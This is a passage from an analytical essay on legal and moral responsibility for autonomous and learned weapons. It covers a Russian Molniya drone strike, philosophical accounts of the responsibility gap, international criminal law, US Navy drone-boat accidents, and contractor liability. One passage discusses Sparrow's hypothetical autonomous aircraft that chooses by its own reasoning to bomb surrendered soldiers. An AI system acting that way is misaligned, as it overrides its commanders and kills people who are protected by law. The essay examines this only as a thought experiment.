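Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so he expected that societies would have to accept the gap or find new ideas of responsibility.

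The second step fits the Molniya fairly well. Nothing suggests that its model kept learning after deployment, but the people who trained it could not have listed every image it would label a tank. The inference from the second step to the third is weak, because a person can lack control over one aspect of an event and have full control over another. The planners could not determine which tank the drone would aim at, but they did determine that a bomb would fly to a petrol station with houses around it. Similarly, a man who drives down a school street with his eyes shut cannot predict which child he will hit, but no one would excuse him for that reason.

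In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) starts from the premise that a side fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, because we owe even our enemies at least that much. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has its own reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. Sparrow then asks who could be held responsible for the deaths.

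Sparrow argues that the programmers cannot fairly be held responsible. If they warned the army of the system's limits, the army accepted the risk. They also cannot control a machine that learns and chooses for itself, much as parents cannot control their adult children. It would be unfair to blame the commander who gave the order, because his orders do not determine what such a machine attacks. The machine itself cannot be punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow therefore concludes that it is wrong to use these weapons.

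Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that are autonomous in a strong sense, and he accepts that a commander is responsible for cruder weapons, such as a long-range shell that may land in the wrong place. The Molniya looks much more like the shell. According to IRTAFAX, Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described its system as a tool that people program in advance and train to recognise particular objects. If that is accurate, the commander is responsible by Sparrow's reasoning. His moral premise still matters here because nobody in Russia has answered for the three deaths.

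### Blame for launching an unpredictable weapon

The usual reply to both philosophers is to look for the fault in the decision to launch, as with the commander who sent the trained boat in among the fishing fleet. The planners needed to see only that a drone of unknown accuracy would carry several kilograms of explosive past people's homes. They could be at fault without foreseeing the wall. They also had to consider the effects of a successful strike, since hitting propane tanks at a petrol station could have killed more people than the crash did.

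This reply does not fully restore the responsibility that Matthias and Sparrow say is missing. If one crew had launched all six drones, knowing equally little each time, and five had landed harmlessly in fields, the crew would have been equally careless in all six launches, but only one would have had victims. Blame for taking a risk is not obviously the same as blame for three deaths. This oddity also exists in criminal law, where a drunk driver who kills someone gets a longer sentence than one who gets home safely, so it is not specific to learned control.

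A launch may also kill someone even though everyone involved took proper care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the important question about these weapons is whether they distribute risk fairly, and that some could do so. Similarly, if engineers build a bridge to a demanding standard and a freak storm brings it down, there may be nobody to blame, and people do not conclude that bridges are immoral. Simpson and Müller want public regulation of design and manufacture for this reason. Their defence is of little use to Russia unless someone set such a standard for the Molniya and checked that the drone met it, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

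### Command authority and orders fixed in advance

In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke (2013) compares autonomous weapons to human soldiers, whose superiors decide where they go, what they carry and when they may fire. The superiors therefore share responsibility for what soldiers do within those limits, and Schulzke thinks the same holds for autonomous weapons. By this reasoning, whoever selected the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and whoever cleared an experimental drone for use over the city would share responsibility for the strike.

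Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a high-ranking person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever a weapon does. This would guarantee that someone is answerable, and an officer who has to sign might ask better questions about the tests. But consenting to take the blame does not put a person at fault. A general who signed for 10,000 drones could be unjustly imprisoned over a defect in one of them that a factory had concealed from him.

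Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, takes a more practical idea from medicine. A patient who expects to lose the ability to speak can write an advance care directive setting out which treatments she will accept. When the doctors act on it months later, the decision is still hers. Devitt suggests that commanders could write an "advance control directive" in the same way, thinking through their decisions before an operation in which the weapon will act too fast, or over too long a period, for a person to follow. On this view, human command can be meaningful even if nobody is supervising at the moment of the strike. By contrast, the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado was formally in control when it fired, but had about a minute to think.

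A directive for a drone might allow it to attack fuel tanks inside the fence of one military depot, between two and four in the morning. It might also require the drone to turn away, fly to an empty field and keep its warhead unarmed if the model has not recognised a tank with 90 per cent confidence by 400 metres out. Programmers can write the area and the hours as plain rules, which the drone can apply with a clock and a map. But the clause about tanks depends on what the model labels a tank, and its 90 per cent confidence may be much less reliable in fog.

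A doctor who finds that the patient's situation is nothing like the one she imagined can also stop and ask the family or a court. A drone without a radio link can't receive new instructions, so the commander has to foresee the exceptions, which is where learned systems cause the most trouble.

The Molniya's programming was already a crude directive that specified a place and a set of target types. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it included a condition about people nearby. Devitt's proposal alone would therefore not have saved the three victims, but a proper written directive would at least have let investigators see who decided to leave that condition out.

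### The law on precautions

International humanitarian law binds people and states, so their duties still apply when software selects the aim point. Russia and Ukraine are parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which expands the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians to a minimum. They must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

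A crew with no radio link to its drone cannot cancel a strike after launch. Artillery crews cannot call back a shell either, but a shell lands soon after they fire it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone would take 18 minutes to fly 30 kilometres, long enough for a bus to stop at the petrol station. If the crew cannot check the target during the flight, the planners have to check it more carefully beforehand or pick a place where little will change in 18 minutes.

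The rest of the analysis depends on whether the petrol station was a civilian object. Under Article 52, it was one unless it made an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offered a definite military advantage. A station that fuelled army trucks might qualify as a military objective. It is not publicly known whether this one did, and the accounts include no Russian justification for the strike.

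If the station did not qualify as a military objective, the planners could not lawfully attack it with any weapon. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilian objects. A prosecutor would have to show that the accused knew the station was civilian and meant to attack it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone understood the model, so the responsibility gap does not arise in that case.

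### Intent and recklessness

The case is harder if the station was a lawful target, or if the crew honestly believed that it was. The crew would then have aimed at fuel tanks and killed bystanders by missing. Most war crimes require intent. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". In the Bemba case, ICC judges (2009) read this as requiring near certainty. A crew that knew of a one-in-ten chance of hitting the apartment building and launched anyway would probably not meet that standard.

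The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view. In the 2003 trial of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops sniped at and shelled civilians in Sarajevo, the judges held that a "wilful" attack on civilians includes a reckless one. A reckless person knows of the risk and accepts it, whereas a negligent person should have known of it but did not. On this reading, a court might convict a crew that saw the one-in-ten chance and accepted it, but would not convict a crew that had never thought to ask about the risk.

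The ICC can try crimes committed in Ukraine even though Russia has not joined the court. Soldiers who launched the drone could plead that they were following orders, but that is a defence under Article 33 only if they were legally bound to obey the order, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. A private might have this defence if his captain lied to him that the station was refuelling armoured vehicles, but the captain would not.

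### Commanders, developers and the state

An officer who orders a crime is directly responsible for it. Command responsibility covers superiors who let a crime happen without ordering it. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it applies when forces under a commander's effective control commit crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent, repress or report for prosecution. A drone cannot form an intention, so it cannot commit a crime. This is a more basic obstacle to applying command responsibility here than the lack of foresight that Scherer pointed out.

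The doctrine does apply to the people around the drone. If a launch crew knowingly sent Molniyas at civilians and their colonel ignored the reports, he could be responsible for the crew's crimes. If the crew did not know they were attacking civilians and so committed no crime, the doctrine would not make him responsible. But a colonel who knew what the crew did not could still be responsible under Article 25, which says a person can commit a crime through someone else, even someone who is not criminally responsible.

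Extending command responsibility to cover machines would stretch the doctrine considerably. Some lawyers may still want to do it, because the "should have known" standard is one of the few places where international criminal law punishes ignorance. Courts could punish much the same conduct under a new offence of deploying a weapon without taking reasonable steps to find out how it behaves, which would have the advantage of describing what the officer did wrong.

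The developers are less directly connected to the deaths. A model that recognises propane tanks can be used to attack a military depot as well as a petrol station, and under the Rome Statute a person who assists a crime is usually liable only if they did so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The unencrypted code could help show whether the developers had that purpose. Training images that were mostly of ordinary petrol stations would be evidence of it, although the public accounts mention only terrain images and target types. Nvidia's connection is even less direct. The company told Tom's Hardware that it does not sell the modules in Russia, that resellers do offer used ones, and that it cannot track them after sale. Civil claims against manufacturers follow different rules, which matter more when a navy buys the system under contract.

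State responsibility is the easiest of the four to establish. Under the International Law Commission's articles of 2001, the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as an act of the state, even when they exceed their instructions. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Since soldiers launched the drone, a lawyer for the victims' families could establish the state's responsibility by showing that its forces failed to take feasible precautions, without having to show what the model selected or that any particular officer had a guilty mind.

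The families would still have to prove a violation, because not every civilian death in war is one, and then find somewhere to bring a claim. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, records claims but cannot make Russia pay them. Compensation from a state would also not identify who sent the drone, and Sparrow thinks identifying that person is part of what the dead are owed.

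### When ignorance is an excuse

Suppose a sergeant asks how the drone avoids buildings. The developer gives him a report of 200 test flights in which it cleared every obstacle, after deleting another 40 in which it hit walls. The sergeant plans a route like those in the report, and the drone hits a block of flats. The sergeant is excused because he did not know what would happen, and the developer is to blame.

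A second sergeant receives no report and does not ask for one. He knows as much about how the drone actually behaves as the first sergeant did, but he is at fault for not knowing that nobody had given him any grounds for trusting it near houses, because he could have found that out. If he does ask and his captain orders him to launch anyway, the captain bears most of the blame. A conscript can do little more than ask, or refuse an order that is plainly unlawful.

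A team could also test honestly over many kinds of street and still lose a drone because of a pattern of shadow that nobody had thought of. In that case, Matthias is right that no one is at fault. But better tests should make such accidents rarer, and they resemble ordinary aircraft crashes caused by hidden cracks or freak gusts.

The second sergeant's case is the legally difficult one. He is morally at fault, but he was negligent rather than reckless, and the war crimes that best fit the strike require more than negligence. An army that explains nothing to its crews therefore makes them harder to convict, which gives it an incentive to keep them uninformed. The kind of ban that states have been discussing in Geneva, on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate, would address the weapon. Armies could also counter the incentive directly by requiring a named officer to obtain the test results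 before each new version flies, and disciplining any officer who does not, whether or not anybody dies.

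## The US Navy's drone boats and the liability of contractors

An officer who has to obtain the test results before a launch must first find out who holds them. This can be difficult with the US Navy's small drone boats, because one company may build the boat while another writes the software that steers it. In the summer of 2025, two of these boats collided off California, and another capsized the support boat that was towing it. Nobody was badly hurt. If somebody had died, an American court would have had to determine what each supplier knew and what the Navy had approved, because a supplier's liability can depend on both.

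### The accidents of June and July 2025

On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine came on. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Emergency crews recovered him, and he declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the uncrewed boat had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

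Reuters reported on 20 August that the towed boat came from BlackSea Technologies, and revealed the second accident. During a July test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. BlackSea built one of the two boats and its rival Saronic built the other, but Reuters does not say which one stalled. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a black boat approaching a drifting grey one at high speed.

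BlackSea makes the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), which the U.S. Navy assigns to two squadrons for testing and experiments. Saronic makes the 24-foot Corsair. The defence company L3Harris supplied autonomy software for some of the boats under a contract with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests. The published reports do not establish whose autonomy software was running on the boats in the accidents, and they do not name the supplier of the onboard controls, which turn a command such as "ahead at ten knots" into engine and rudder settings.

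A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved a combination of software failures and human error, and that communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The account comes from a single anonymous source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, but it fits the Navy's earlier statement about an inadvertent command.

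Another failure had happened in May but became public only in November. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reported that the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when they rejected their inputs and went to idle. The clean-up took all night, and the last boats were towed ashore at nine the next morning. The boats used Lattice, autonomy software made by Anduril Industries. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and of "misguidances" by the company. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely.

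Anduril has defended failures in testing as a normal part of developing weapons quickly. Two of its Altius aerial drones also failed in Air Force tests, according to a separate Reuters report. Anduril's defence is reasonable for the stalled boats, because tests exist to find such faults, but it doesn't address the sailors' complaint that the company's representatives had misled the people working beside the boats.

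The designers may even have intended a boat to idle when it could not interpret its commands. That is a sensible precaution for a single boat on an empty sea, but in a group of fast boats an idling boat becomes an obstacle. The July collision began with a boat standing still.

### Whether a learned component failed

No published account traces any of these failures to a learned component. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) calls them AI failures, but that entry is machine-written, and it classifies the boats as AI systems because they navigate autonomously, which doesn't explain the accidents. The only publicly described cause lies in the connection between two sets of software, and such a connection can fail even when both programs are entirely conventional.

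A learned component could still have contributed to the collision. The moving boat failed to avoid a stationary one, and many designers would use a trained network to detect obstacles. But the moving boat may have received a bad command, or had its obstacle avoidance switched off for the test. Investigators would need the logs from both boats to determine what happened.

### What happened to the contracts

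After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused its nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, two people told Reuters. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Pentagon did not explain the pause.

Saronic later received a $392 million production contract for the Corsair (The Maritime Executive, *Saronic Secures $392M Unmanned-Vessel Contract From the U.S. Navy*, 2025), and the Navy Secretary praised it for going from prototype to production in under a year. In September 2026 the Navy also chose Saronic as one of three companies to build ten medium uncrewed vessels each, at an average of $40 million a vessel (Military Times, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M per vessel*, 2026). On the public evidence, the Pentagon suspended a software supplier whose part in the accidents nobody had established, and gave an order about twenty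 times as large to a company whose boat was in the collision. It may have had good reasons for these decisions that it hasn't made public.

The Navy office that buys the boats came under review after a series of setbacks. The Navy had already dismissed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, after a complaint to the inspector general. Reuters does not connect his dismissal with the accidents.

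### How split supply divides knowledge

Suppose that one company builds the trained boat's hull and onboard controls, and another supplies the helm. The first company's controller starts the engine whenever it receives a speed above zero, which saves the operator a separate start command. The second company's software repeats its last speed command after losing and regaining its radio link, so that a short interruption does not end a mission. Each choice is reasonable. But if the link drops at sea and comes back while the boat is under tow in a harbour, the engine starts. Engineers at either company could check their own program line by line and find nothing wrong with it. (This example is invented, and nobody has said that the June accident happened this way.)

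Learned control adds a further difficulty, because training builds assumptions about the hull into the policy. Suppose the policy learned in a simulator where the engine responds to the throttle in 0.2 seconds. The hull company then releases an update that makes the engine run more smoothly but delays its response to 0.8 seconds. At 30 knots the boat covers about nine metres in the extra 0.6 seconds, so a policy that used to pass a kayak at one metre may now hit it, even though its weights haven't changed. The hull company made the update without knowing that the delay matters to the policy, and the software company is unaware of the delay.

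The software company usually holds the training data, the simulator and the source code, and knows which kinds of encounter the policy handled badly in training. The hull company knows how the engine and rudder behave when they are worn or overheated. The Navy has the results of its own trials but may get only a summary of the suppliers' trials. After an accident, the software company may have the log of the commands its software sent, while the hull company has the log of what the engine did.

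The crew gets a manual, a short course and whatever the company's representative tells them on the quay, and probably won't learn about the 0.2 seconds from any of these. They need an instruction that covers the practical consequence, such as to isolate the engine before towing or to keep the boat away from kayaks until somebody has tested the new engine software. Writing that instruction requires combining the two companies' knowledge, and neither company has much reason to do this unless a contract pays for it.

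### What the contract has to settle

Data rights determine what the Navy may do with software and technical information. Under the Defense Department's standard clauses, these rights depend largely on who paid for development. The government can generally use, change and share software as it likes if it paid for all the development, but may have little more than permission to run software developed at the supplier's expense. A start-up that develops its product with investors' money can therefore keep its source code, and may refuse to let the Navy show it to the company that makes the hull.

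The Navy bought the medium vessels under a more flexible kind of contract, a production Other Transaction agreement, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. The standard clauses do not automatically apply to these agreements, so the parties negotiate their own. This attracts companies that dislike Pentagon paperwork, but a hurried buyer can forget to ask for a term it needs. A right to use data is also little help if the contract does not require the supplier to deliver the data. For a trained model, the required deliverables should include the weights, the reward, a description of the training data and enough of the simulator to repeat the tests. The source code of the program that runs on the boat contains none of these.

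The contract also needs to cover how logs are kept and who can access them. If the two companies' clocks differ by two seconds and an accident lasts three, investigators may not be able to tell whether the boat stalled before or after it received a command. The contract could require both companies to record every message between their systems, using one clock, and to give the Navy its own copy. Without that copy, investigators would have to request the evidence from companies that may be found responsible.

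Updates are harder to negotiate. Software companies want to release improvements quickly, and a navy that insists on months of review may keep a dangerous fault in service. A reasonable term would require each company to notify the Navy and the other supplier of every change, and would specify which changes trigger new tests. A new colour for the map display needs no tests, but the hull company's engine update needs collision trials with both parts together, even though the learned helm is the same. The contract should also specify who pays for those trials, or each company will argue that the other's change made them necessary.

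The May exercise shows why the contract should also cover support in the field. When 30 boats stop at night, the sailors need to know whom to call and whether they may change a setting themselves. If only the company's engineers understand the configuration, they in practice share command of the exercise, although they are outside the chain of command. A supplier may also use a contract to limit what the armed forces do with its model, which was at issue in the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

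### The government contractor defence

These terms also affect who pays compensation. In April 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia Beach but drowned because he could not get out of the helicopter. The escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and other equipment obstructed its handle. Boyle's father sued the helicopter's manufacturer, and a jury awarded him $725,000.

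He also claimed that the company had badly repaired part of the automatic flight control system. The appeal court rejected this claim because he had not shown that the company's repair, rather than the Navy's own work, caused the malfunction. Someone injured by a drone boat could easily lose in the same way, since each supplier can blame the other.

On the hatch, the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) created what lawyers call the government contractor defence. By five votes to four, the Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

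1. the government approved "reasonably precise specifications" for the equipment;
2. what the supplier delivered matched those specifications; and
3. the supplier told the government of any danger in using it that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The Court based its reasoning on a statute that lets people sue the federal government for negligence but not for officials' discretionary decisions. Choosing a military design is such a decision, because it may trade safety for combat effectiveness. If victims could sue the supplier instead, the supplier would raise its prices and the government would pay anyway. The first two conditions limit the defence to features that a government officer considered. Without the third, a supplier might keep quiet about a risk, since it could lose the contract by disclosing the risk but would not be liable for withholding it.

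The judgment gives two examples of the defence's limits. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the defence would not generally apply, because the manufacturer can meet the order and still include whatever safety feature state law requires. Similarly, an official who orders stock helicopters by model number has not decided which way their hatches open.

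### A reasonably precise specification for learned behaviour

Suppose the trained boat kills a kayaker during a peacetime exercise. It had learned to pass within one metre of kayaks because its reward did not penalise near misses, and a wave pushed the kayak into its path. Her family sues the software company, claiming that the reward was defectively designed.

A specification that describes only performance would probably not protect the company, and the published requirements for the Navy's medium vessels mostly describe performance. A vessel had to be able to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with a load of up to 25 tonnes, and in testing it had to run for about 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles with a single input from a control station. Like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, these figures leave the method to the supplier. The vessels also had to follow the international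 rules for preventing collisions at sea, which require a ship to act "in ample time" but don't specify a distance. The full contracts may contain more detail.

The company's case is much stronger if a Navy engineer read the reward function, noticed that near misses carried no penalty, and accepted this because a boat that stays far from every kayak would be too slow in battle. Boyle protects that trade-off between safety and effectiveness. The company would also have good evidence if officers had watched the boat pass kayaks at one metre in trials and then approved a written requirement that allowed it.

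At the other extreme, the Navy could approve the exact file of weights. A specification containing all 4,994 numbers would be far more precise than any drawing of a hatch, but the officer who signed it could not tell from them how close the boat would come to a kayak. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the campaign group ARI, contrasts learned control with the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, whose behaviour engineers could in principle specify completely and trace afterwards. Because the first condition exists to ensure that an officer considered the feature in dispute, a signature on a file that nobody can interpret should not satisfy it, though a court that looked only for precision might decide otherwise.

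American courts have often accepted a long exchange of drafts and comments between military and company engineers as approval. This could work for a policy that stays the same for a year, but it works poorly for the X-62A, whose engineers retrained its agents overnight, or for any supplier that releases a new version before the Navy has finished reviewing the old one.

A later purchase might also count as approval. In a 1993 case about a military aircraft, Judge Newman's court accepted that the defence could cover replacement parts that the government bought knowing of a design defect. On this reasoning, a navy that reorders a boat after a collision may take on responsibility for the fault if it knows what the fault is. If only the supplier has useful logs, the Navy may reorder the boat without that knowledge.

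### Whether the boat conformed

The second condition is easy to check for a hatch, which either matches the drawing or does not. A specification for learned behaviour is more likely to set a maximum failure rate. Suppose the Navy allows the boats no more than five collisions in 1,000 close encounters, and the fleet has 48 in 10,000. The limit for 10,000 encounters is 50, so the boats conform. Even if those collisions hurt 48 people, the injuries would fall within a risk that the Navy had accepted in writing.

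If the fleet has 80 collisions instead, the boats do not conform. A court could then refuse the defence in all 80 cases, or it could ask whether the shortfall caused each particular collision. Thirty of the 80 collisions are above the limit, so the chance that a given victim was hurt in one of those 30 is 37.5 per cent. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that causation is more likely than not, so all 80 victims could fail even though the company delivered worse boats than it had promised.

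If the Navy approved version 12 of the software but the boat was running an unapproved version 13, the supplier cannot easily claim that the boat conformed to the specification. The defence therefore gives suppliers a reason to report updates, but only if somebody records which version each boat is running.

*Boyle* also covers only design defects. A manufacturer that fails to build what the design requires usually cannot use the defence. The Fifth Circuit's *Bailey v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1993) concerned an aircraft alleged to have both design and manufacturing defects. Trained weights are hard to classify as either. Every copy of the boat has the same weights, which makes a bad policy look like a design defect. But if a technician accidentally left all the fog images out of the training data, contrary to the approved plan, the error looks more like a manufacturing defect, such as a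 part that a worker forgot to fit.

### Which dangers the supplier knew

The warning condition in Boyle covers only dangers that the supplier knew of, even if it should have discovered others. This is a significant weakness for learned control. A company that tests its boat in fog and finds that it misses wooden dinghies loses its protection from liability unless it warns the Navy. A competitor that never tests in fog has nothing to report. Suppliers therefore have an incentive not to test, although the condition removes the incentive to hide dangers they have found. The Navy can correct this by requiring the fog tests in the contract.

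It is also unclear when a company counts as knowing what its records contain. The simulator may have stored 40,000 trips in which the boat nearly hit something, without any employee having looked at them. A court might say that the company did not know of the danger because nobody there did. But if an engineer had noted repeated near misses with kayaks in a few of those trips and a manager had told him to move on, it would be hard to deny that the company knew.

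A vague warning should not be enough either. Every supplier can truthfully write that a trained model may behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those of its training. The Navy would learn nothing from this about kayaks or fog, and if it satisfied the condition, every supplier would put it in the manual and disclose nothing more. A useful warning would be that the boat missed 12 of 40 wooden dinghies in fog and that the company does not know why.

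When different companies supply the hull and the software, both can meet the third condition without warning the Navy of a danger. In the towing example, the hull company knew that any speed above zero would start the engine, and the software company knew that its program repeated old commands. Neither knew of the danger, so neither had anything to warn the Navy about. The family of a drowned captain might find that both suppliers had met the condition, although an hour's conversation between their engineers would have revealed the fault. The suppliers would still have to meet the other two conditions, and it is hard to see how an officer could have approved a feature that nobody had noticed.

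The contractor defence can still apply when equipment fails in harsh conditions. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes a 2019 case in which an Osprey aircraft threw up sand as it tried to land. Its engine took in the sand and stalled, and the aircraft crashed. The court upheld the dismissal of claims against the manufacturers because of the contractor defence. Suppliers of learned systems will probably cite such cases when a boat fails in weather missing from its training data. An engine is easier to judge than a learned system, however, because engineers can explain why sand stops it and the Marine Corps can decide how much sand to accept.

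### Combat

A supplier may not need any of this if its weapon kills someone in battle. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter. All 290 people aboard died. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for negligence and the manufacturers of Aegis for defective design.

The plaintiffs lost against both the government and the manufacturers. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit relied on the rule that nobody can sue the government over the combatant activities of its forces in time of war. The court gave three reasons for the rule. Congress did not want the threat of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle, it would be odd to compensate a few victims of negligence when many others are deliberately harmed in war, and few Americans would want to punish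 US forces for mistakes made in defending their own lives. The court extended the rule to the manufacturers because, in its view, neither they nor the government owed a duty of reasonable care to the targets of an authorised attack.

The judges said it made no difference whether the missiles were "smart" or dumb, so the same protection would presumably apply if a learned weapon misidentified an airliner. The court's first reason is weaker for the manufacturer, though. A captain under attack has minutes to decide and may hesitate if he is worried about liability, but a software company has months to choose its training data, and a little more caution in that choice would be good.

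In a footnote, the court said its reasoning about the manufacturers would differ if the crew had known that the aircraft was civilian, because there would then be no negligence claim against them. It also observed that Aegis might have been intended partly to protect American service members. That leaves more room for a claim by a sailor hit by his own side's weapon, like the Patriot claim by Nathan White's widow.

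In April 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the legal protection of contractors in war zones. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was badly injured when he confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked on the base under the contractor Fluor, and the Army found that Fluor had not supervised him as instructed. A lower court had blocked Hencely's suit because it arose from combatant activities. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. The majority read Boyle as protecting a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing the victim complains of.

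Hencely concerned a service, not the design of a weapon, so it does not simply overrule Koohi. The Navy itself decided to fire at the airliner in Koohi, which may be enough to keep the manufacturers' protection. But a software company could no longer assume it is safe from liability just because its boat was in a war zone. If it installed an update against the Navy's instructions and the boat rammed a friendly patrol craft, Hencely would help the injured crew's claim. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* quotes a lawyer who thinks contractors will now have to show a "close link" between their conduct and a specific federal policy.

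The June accident happened in a California harbour, which was not a combat zone, so Koohi would not have protected the suppliers from liability if the captain had been seriously hurt.

### Arguments over the shield

The best argument for protecting suppliers is that a jury in one state should not decide how safe a weapon has to be. A combat boat that gave way to every kayak might be useless against an enemy who knew it would do so. If the Navy has weighed that risk and chosen the faster boat, the supplier has done what its customer asked. The majority in Boyle also feared that a stricter rule would discourage suppliers from taking part in design, where their knowledge could make equipment safer. Justice Alito, dissenting in Hencely, added that trials could expose sensitive documents and subject commanders to cross-examination about wartime decisions.

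Justice Brennan, who dissented in Boyle, thought that the approval might be no more than a "rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. This objection is much stronger for learned control than for a hatch, because an engineer could see which way the hatch opened, while an official can study a trained policy at length without finding out what it does near a kayak. Brennan also pointed out that the defence would have barred claims by children on a beach if the helicopter had landed on them, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact such a defence. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (Clark, 2025) notes that Justice Scalia wrote the majority opinion even though he usually opposed judge-made law of this kind.

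The argument about prices is less convincing than the Court made it sound. If suppliers had to pay for accidents and raised their prices, the Navy would pay more for a dangerous boat than for a safe one, which is useful information for a buyer. Under the defence, the injured people bear that cost instead. The defence is especially hard on members of the armed forces, who generally cannot sue the government for injuries in service and so are left with only their military benefits.

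A single accident could bankrupt a small software company, and the Navy might reasonably want to prevent that. It could agree to cover the company's liability above a certain amount, as the government already does for some unusually hazardous work, and victims would still receive compensation. Congress can also protect suppliers openly, as it has for contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme. Either course would require someone to decide that the risk was worth taking, a decision the contractor defence assumes someone has already made.

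### The comparison with English law

English law has no direct counterpart to Boyle, and it gives soldiers a better chance of suing the government. Two days after the Patriot crew hit the Tornado in March 2003, a British tank fired on another near Basra and killed Corporal Stephen Allbutt. His family and two injured soldiers claimed that the Ministry of Defence should have provided identification equipment and better recognition training. In Smith v Ministry of Defence (2013), the UK Supreme Court let the claims proceed by four votes to three, whereas an American soldier with the same complaint could not have sued his own government. The court accepted that nobody can sue over decisions made in the heat of battle, but refused to extend this immunity to earlier planning and procurement.

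A British kayaker's family could also sue the boat's producer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, without having to prove negligence. The producer can escape liability if a producer of such goods could not have been expected to discover the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. But a company that had never tested its boat in fog could not rely on its own ignorance, because this defence depends on what a producer might have been expected to discover, rather than on what the supplier knew, as in Boyle. The supplier of a component has a separate defence if the fault lay wholly in the design of the finished product or in its manufacturer's instructions. The parties could still argue at length over whether software counts as a product when a company supplies it separately from the hull.

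## The US directive on autonomous weapons and what testing can show

A supplier's defence in an American court can depend on what a government officer approved. The Pentagon's rules on approving weapons that select their own targets are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive sets conditions for developing and using fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that it does not ban them, although news reports have often taken it for a ban.

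### Which systems the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla is a specific group, but a type of ship is not. If the reports from Zaporizhzhia are right, the Molniya would count as autonomous, because people chose the petrol station but told the drone only what kind of object to look for.

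These definitions do not depend on whether a system uses learning. Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system even though it runs on written rules, and a boat steered by a learned controller is semi-autonomous if a sailor picks every target.

The directive also leaves out unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the trained boat unless someone mounts a weapon on it, however close the boat passes to kayaks. Even then, the directive is chiefly meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or things that the commander did not intend to attack. Accidentally hitting a kayak hardly fits that description, though the general safety standard that the directive cites would still apply. The directive is therefore much more useful for concerns about learned targeting than for a wingman's concern about which way the aircraft beside him will turn.

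### What it requires for commanders and operators

The directive's best-known clause requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. The right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon, according to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. A person doesn't have to approve each shot, because a commander can exercise the judgment before launch by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

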